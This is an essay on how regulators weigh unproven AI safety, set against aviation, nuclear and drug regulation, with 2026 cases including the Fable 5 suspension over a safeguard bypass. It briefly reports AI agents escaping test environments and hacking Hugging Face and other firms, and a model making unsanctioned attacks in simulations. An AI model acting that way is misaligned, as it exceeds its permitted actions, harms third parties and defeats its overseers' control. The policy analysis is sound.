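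OpenAI gave up a launch the day before its annual developer event, which counts in its favor. But a company that sometimes decides against its own interest may still give itself the benefit of the doubt in closer cases. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had called its most aligned model to date. On the day OpenAI confirmed that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models.

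The objection is strongest when the uncertainty is wide. Suppose a company will release a model only if the chance of a disaster is below 1%. If the evidence supports a range of 3% to 5%, even a company eager to release the model has to hold it back. If the range is 0.1% to 10%, the company can choose a number on either side of the limit, and nobody can show it chose wrongly.

OpenAI has taken some steps to limit this freedom. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement learning run, though it described full safety cases as a long-term aim. In November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company, under rules on conflicts of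 interest, disputes and publication.

Outside assessors can show that a company's estimate is too optimistic, and the company has a reason to listen if they might publish their findings. But they can't stop a release unless the company has agreed to be bound by those findings. A company could agree to this without giving up every decision. For example, it could let the assessors delay a release for a month whenever they estimate that the risk is above the limit and the company estimates that it is below.

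## How regulators and governments have acted on unproven safety

AI companies mostly decide for themselves how much evidence of safety is enough. In aviation, nuclear power and medicine, public authorities decide, and they have spent decades working out what to do about products whose failure rate nobody can measure in advance.

### Aviation judges software by how engineers made it

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses the term *risk threshold* for a limit on how likely a given harm may be. The airliner target of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is such a threshold. Engineers can estimate whether a pump or an engine meets its share of the target because they know how often such parts wear out. They can't do this for software because, as Butler and Finelli showed, the testing would take far too long.

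Aviation regulators accept an industry standard, DO-178C, that doesn't require developers to show the failure rate of aircraft software. It sorts software into five levels according to the worst effect a fault could have. At the top level, where a fault could destroy the aircraft, developers have to meet 71 objectives, such as tracing the code back to written requirements and having someone other than the programmer check much of the work. The manufacturer has to do more work when a fault could do more harm, although nobody knows how much each objective lowers the failure rate.

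This has worked well for faults in the code, but it depends on the manufacturer correctly judging what a fault could do. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct a mistaken activation, so it didn't rate the hazard as catastrophic. One of the planes crashed in October 2018. That December, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated in an internal analysis that without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of roughly 45 years.

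The FAA warned pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second plane crashed in March 2019, less than five months after the first, and the two crashes killed 346 people. An estimate of one crash every three years had seemed to leave time for a repair, but it depended on nearly all crews responding correctly to the warning. If fewer did, the true rate would have been much higher.

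Before an aircraft goes on sale, the manufacturer bears the uncertainty about its safety, because it can't sell the plane until it has done the required work. Once the plane is in service, passengers bear the uncertainty unless the regulator grounds the fleet, and the burden of proof shifts to those who want it grounded. Two days after the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, when other countries had already grounded the plane, the FAA still said it had no basis for doing so. It grounded the plane the next day.

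### Sizewell B and the limit on claims

At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which opened in 1995, software shuts down the reactor in an emergency. Britain's nuclear regulator limited how reliable the operator could claim this software was, and the safety case assumed no better than one failure in 1,000 demands. The software may well have been much more reliable, but the operator got no credit for reliability it couldn't demonstrate.

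Koessler and colleagues cite the British limits on the risk that a nuclear plant may pose to a member of the public. A chance of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, many industries require operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

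Suppose for simplicity that the reactor needs an emergency shutdown once a year and that a failure to shut down would kill somebody. The software alone would then leave a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the limit. The hardwired backup, with its target of one failure in 10,000 demands, would reduce the risk to 1 in 10 million if the two systems failed independently. But they may not fail independently, because both designs could rest on the same misunderstanding of how an accident develops. To keep the risk below 1 in a million, the backup must fail in fewer than one in 1,000 of the cases where the software has failed. This is a good reason to build the backup from different technology, as the designers of Sizewell B did.

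Because the software's reliability was uncertain, the operator paid for a second system and for independent analysts to check the code, and passed some of the cost on to its customers. But the regulator didn't make it wait for proof that the software was nearly perfect. A regulator could treat AI safeguards the same way. If it let no developer claim that a classifier stops more than 99% of attacks, a developer that needed to stop 99.99% would have to add a different kind of barrier, such as an access control.

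### Medicine approves some products with evidence still owed

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can grant *accelerated approval* to a drug for a serious condition when early evidence, such as a shrinking tumor, makes a benefit reasonably likely. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit.

In February 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. In the trial supporting the approval, 37% of the women who received the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those who received a placebo. A confirmatory trial with about 1,700 participants, published in 2019, found almost no difference, with 11% of women on the drug and 11.5% on the placebo giving birth before 35 weeks. The FDA proposed withdrawing approval in 2020, but the manufacturer objected, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

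For 12 years, patients took the drug Makena without knowing whether it worked, while its makers earned money from it and had little reason to find out quickly. In 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and made it quicker to withdraw that approval. An AI company that gets a permission by promising later evidence has the same incentive to be slow, so the permission should lapse unless the evidence arrives on time.

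The FDA normally requires a new review before a manufacturer makes a significant change to a medical device, which would be a heavy burden for AI software that improves with new data. For devices that use AI, the manufacturer can instead submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which lists the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what results will count as a pass. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another review.

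For example, the plan for a hypothetical program that looks for strokes on adults' brain scans might let the manufacturer retrain it on scans from more hospitals, provided that it still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fresh test set. Using it on children would fall outside the plan and need a new review. The manufacturer must produce the evidence for each update, while patients bear the risk that the agreed test misses a problem.

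This approach suits updates to an AI agent with one narrow job. It is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because the developer can't list in advance what the next version will be able to do.

### The United States suspends Fable 5

No comparable practice existed for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, when the US government intervened in June 2026. On June 2, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review. Developers could offer the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

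Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on June 11. The next day, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then required government approval before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users'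 nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had cut off all users.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

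### What evidence was public

Nearly all the public evidence about the bypass came from Anthropic. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reported that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

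Anthropic later tested other models on the same material and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

The government made its case mainly through unnamed officials, who felt they had "proof" that Amazon's findings raised national security concerns, according to a summary of Politico's reporting by IAPP, a privacy association. Officials also described the controls as a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate, Fortune (2026) reports. A source said the administration acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked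 to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the decision depended on the bypass.

Anthropic objected to both the standard and the process. It argued that nobody can make a model completely resistant to narrow bypasses, so recalling models over them would "essentially halt all new model deployments" in the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

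The first objection is strong for the reported technique. Withdrawing a model prevents harm only if the model helps attackers do something they couldn't otherwise do, and here weaker models gave the same help. But Anthropic completed these comparisons after the suspension, and on June 12 officials had a reason to fear something worse, because a bypass discovered within two days of launch makes it more likely that others exist.

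Anthropic's earlier testing couldn't rule out a more serious bypass. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable without finding a universal jailbreak. If they spent 3,000 hours, the 3/n formula gives an upper limit of one discovery per 1,000 hours. At that rate, attackers who spent 10,000 hours could expect to find ten.

That uncertainty could justify a brief precaution, but the government's was poorly targeted. The danger was that somebody would use Fable for cyberattacks, but the directive restricted people by nationality rather than limiting what they could do with the model. Fable already passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Sending all cybersecurity requests there for two weeks would have removed much of the danger without disrupting everyone else's work.

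The suspension also created risks. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reports that automated work stopped partway through and that companies rushed to replace Fable with rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Some of those users may have switched to a model that had weaker safeguards and could produce the same results as the reported bypass.

### How the suspension ended

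On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to trusted partners, about 100 organizations according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), while Fable stayed offline. The less protected model came back first, but limiting access to a small group of vetted users can be a better safeguard than using a classifier on a model open to the public.

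The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Sobhan reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. According to Anthropic, government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure covers only one known technique, so it is weak evidence about untried ones.

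The new classifier makes more mistakes on ordinary coding requests. Anthropic gives its classifiers a "safety margin", which means that they block some requests that are probably harmless. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful. A narrow margin blocks 90 of them along with 10,000 harmless requests, while a wide one blocks 99 along with 50,000 harmless requests. The wide margin therefore stops nine more harmful requests but mistakenly refuses 40,000 more harmless ones. It is worth having if a harmful request does at least about 4,400 times as much damage as a mistaken refusal, which is plausible for an attack on a bank. Legitimate users bear much of the burden of the uncertainty.

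*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. Officials had told the company that the restrictions would end once it had addressed their security concerns, which left the officials free to decide what counted as addressing them. If they had named a test in advance, such as a limit on how often the technique could succeed, other developers could have prepared for it.

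### GPT-5.6, customer by customer

The government also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 before its launch. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, calls this the first such request to an American AI company. The request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during a preview.

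The preview began on June 26 with about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI thought the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks, and rated it below the Critical threshold in its own safety policy. The company complied because it saw this as the quickest route to a broad release, but wrote that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users and defenders. The general release came on July 9, according to Automated Home.

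Restricting the GPT-5.6 preview to 20 approved companies was less drastic than suspending Fable, because no customer lost a tool they already depended on. It limited how many people could misuse the model while testing continued. But it can't have revealed much about misuse, because those companies were unlikely to attack anyone. The preview would have been more informative if the government had also invited skilled testers to try to misuse the model.

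Customer approval also didn't address the danger that emerged that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests. A government that vets only a model's customers can miss what the model does during testing, before it has customers.

Both companies wanted the administration to replace these case-by-case decisions with a codified process. That would also help the government, because officials who have to improvise will find it hard to show that they treat competitors alike, especially when one competitor is already in a dispute with the administration, as Anthropic was over military use of its models.

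### Europe's safety margins

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". These are currently models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). Developers can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice.

Under the Code, whose text is available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers sort each risk into tiers. They must define the tiers by a model's abilities, although they may add estimates of the risk itself. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, using a safety margin for three uncertainties: the model may become more capable after the assessment, the assessment may have underestimated its abilities, and the safeguards may work less well than expected.

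Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1% chance of some serious harm and estimates the chance at 0.2%. Its past estimates have been too low by a factor of up to three, and its safeguards might let through twice as much as they did in tests. The chance could then be 1.2%, so the developer shouldn't go ahead, even though its best estimate is well under the limit.

Under the Code, a developer that finds the risk unacceptable must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess it again. The Code also mentions the precautionary principle and lists gradual expansion of access as a possible safeguard. Wide uncertainty can therefore block a release under the Code. None of the US state laws on frontier AI provides for this.

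The weakness is that the developer chooses both the limit and the margin. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't say how large. In the example, a developer that assumed its estimates were too low by a factor of two rather than three would get 0.8% and could go ahead. It would have to justify that choice in a report to the EU's AI Office, so a lot depends on whether the office has enough experts to challenge it. The chairs who led drafting of this part of the Code thought the office's AI safety unit should grow to 100 people.

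### What the Commission can enforce

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand information from a developer, evaluate a model itself, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act doesn't require developers to get a license before releasing a model. Developers who follow the Code normally send the AI Office their report by the time they release the model, and sometimes up to 15 working days later. The Commission can order new safeguards because of a risk only if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". As with aircraft, the developer has to make the case for safety before release, but the regulator needs evidence of danger afterwards.

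The first test of these powers concerns the agents that escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments and hacked other companies (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, October 2026). By December the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies to its questions, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

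Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Some argue that an exemption for research excludes them. The Hugging Face break-in mostly involved a research model. If the exemption applies, European law would require a safety margin for a model on sale but not for a more dangerous one under test. The Code covers decisions about development and use as well as sale, but it is voluntary and can't extend the law's scope.

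### What the American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks from January 2027 and incident reports within 72 hours, The Paypers reported in November. Illinois has passed a similar law that also takes effect in January 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

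Unknown risk is not grounds for blocking a release under any of the three laws. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that provision. California requires driverless-car companies to get a permit before carrying passengers, but an AI developer needs no permit to release a model.

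California's law can still have an indirect effect, because the state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. If a developer promises in its framework not to release a model until it has ruled out a certain danger, the state can enforce that promise. But this rewards vague promises, because a company that writes "we will consider the evidence carefully" is much less likely to be fined than one that commits to a specific test.

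The American fines are also small, at up to $1 million for a violation in California and for a first violation in New York. By comparison, the maximum European fine for a developer with $50 billion in annual sales would be $1.5 billion. The American fine would matter little to a company that expects to lose $100 million by delaying a launch for a month, though the bad publicity might.

These laws leave the public, rather than developers, to bear most of the uncertainty. Their main benefit is the information from incident reports and audits, which could eventually show how often safeguards fail. That would help a regulator that did have the power to block a release.

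### Should estimates of risk decide?

In principle, Koessler and colleagues would prefer governments and companies to base such decisions on risk thresholds, because these concern the harm itself. A regulator might rule, for example, that a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. It could apply the same limit to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a company would find it harder to measure a risk first and then decide it was acceptable.

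But they think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the only basis for decisions. A strict limit would also tempt companies to produce low estimates. They therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds to trigger safeguards, because testers can measure a model's capabilities more easily than the harm that will follow.

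Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most one percentage point to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that does $10 billion of damage. If 20 groups attempt such an attack each year, and each has a 0.1% chance of success without the model, the model can raise each group's chance to about 0.15% before it reaches the limit. The capability threshold should then be the level at which the model makes attackers about 1.5 times as likely to succeed.

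That answer depends heavily on the number of groups. The model may raise each group's chance sixfold if there are two, but by only a twentieth if there are 200, which is probably too little for any test to detect. The capability threshold doesn't remove the uncertainty about risk, because somebody still has to guess the number of attackers to decide where to set it.

Regulators still have a good reason to make that guess beforehand, because an estimate made the week before a launch is much easier to skew. A regulator can set the threshold in public, with time for criticism, before anyone knows which company's model will cross it.

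Aviation practice supports this approach. The FAA has a numerical target for catastrophic failures but doesn't claim to know whether software meets it. Instead, the severity of a possible fault determines how much work the developer must do, much as a model's abilities would determine its safeguards. Limiting how much credit a safeguard can earn, as was done for the Sizewell B nuclear plant, is a way to use an uncertain estimate without trusting it completely.

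The Fable case is harder for the approach. Nobody disputed that the underlying model was dangerous enough to need strong safeguards, and Anthropic had installed them. The dispute was about whether they were good enough, and settling that requires at least a rough estimate of the remaining risk, which a capability threshold doesn't provide.

Anthropic's proposal for scoring jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, is one attempt at such an estimate. It would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to turn into a real attack and for others to find. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. The scores shouldn't simply be averaged, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools does little harm even if everyone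 knows about it.

The GPT-5.6 case shows that whoever can block a release must also agree to the capability threshold. OpenAI rated the model below its own Critical threshold, but the government restricted the model anyway. The June executive order gave the administration until August to set up a classified process for deciding which models counted as "covered frontier models". A government threshold could settle more disputes than a company's, but if the test stays secret, developers can't prepare for it and outsiders can't check whether the government applies it fairly.

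Koessler and colleagues are right that permission to release a model shouldn't depend on a numerical estimate alone. But their advice is more useful for deciding when a model needs safeguards than for deciding whether those safeguards are adequate. To judge adequacy, regulators need to specify how much remaining risk they will accept and how far they will count an unproven safeguard as reducing risk. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the limit on remaining risk. In June 2026 the US government suspended a model and then allowed it back without publicly specifying either.
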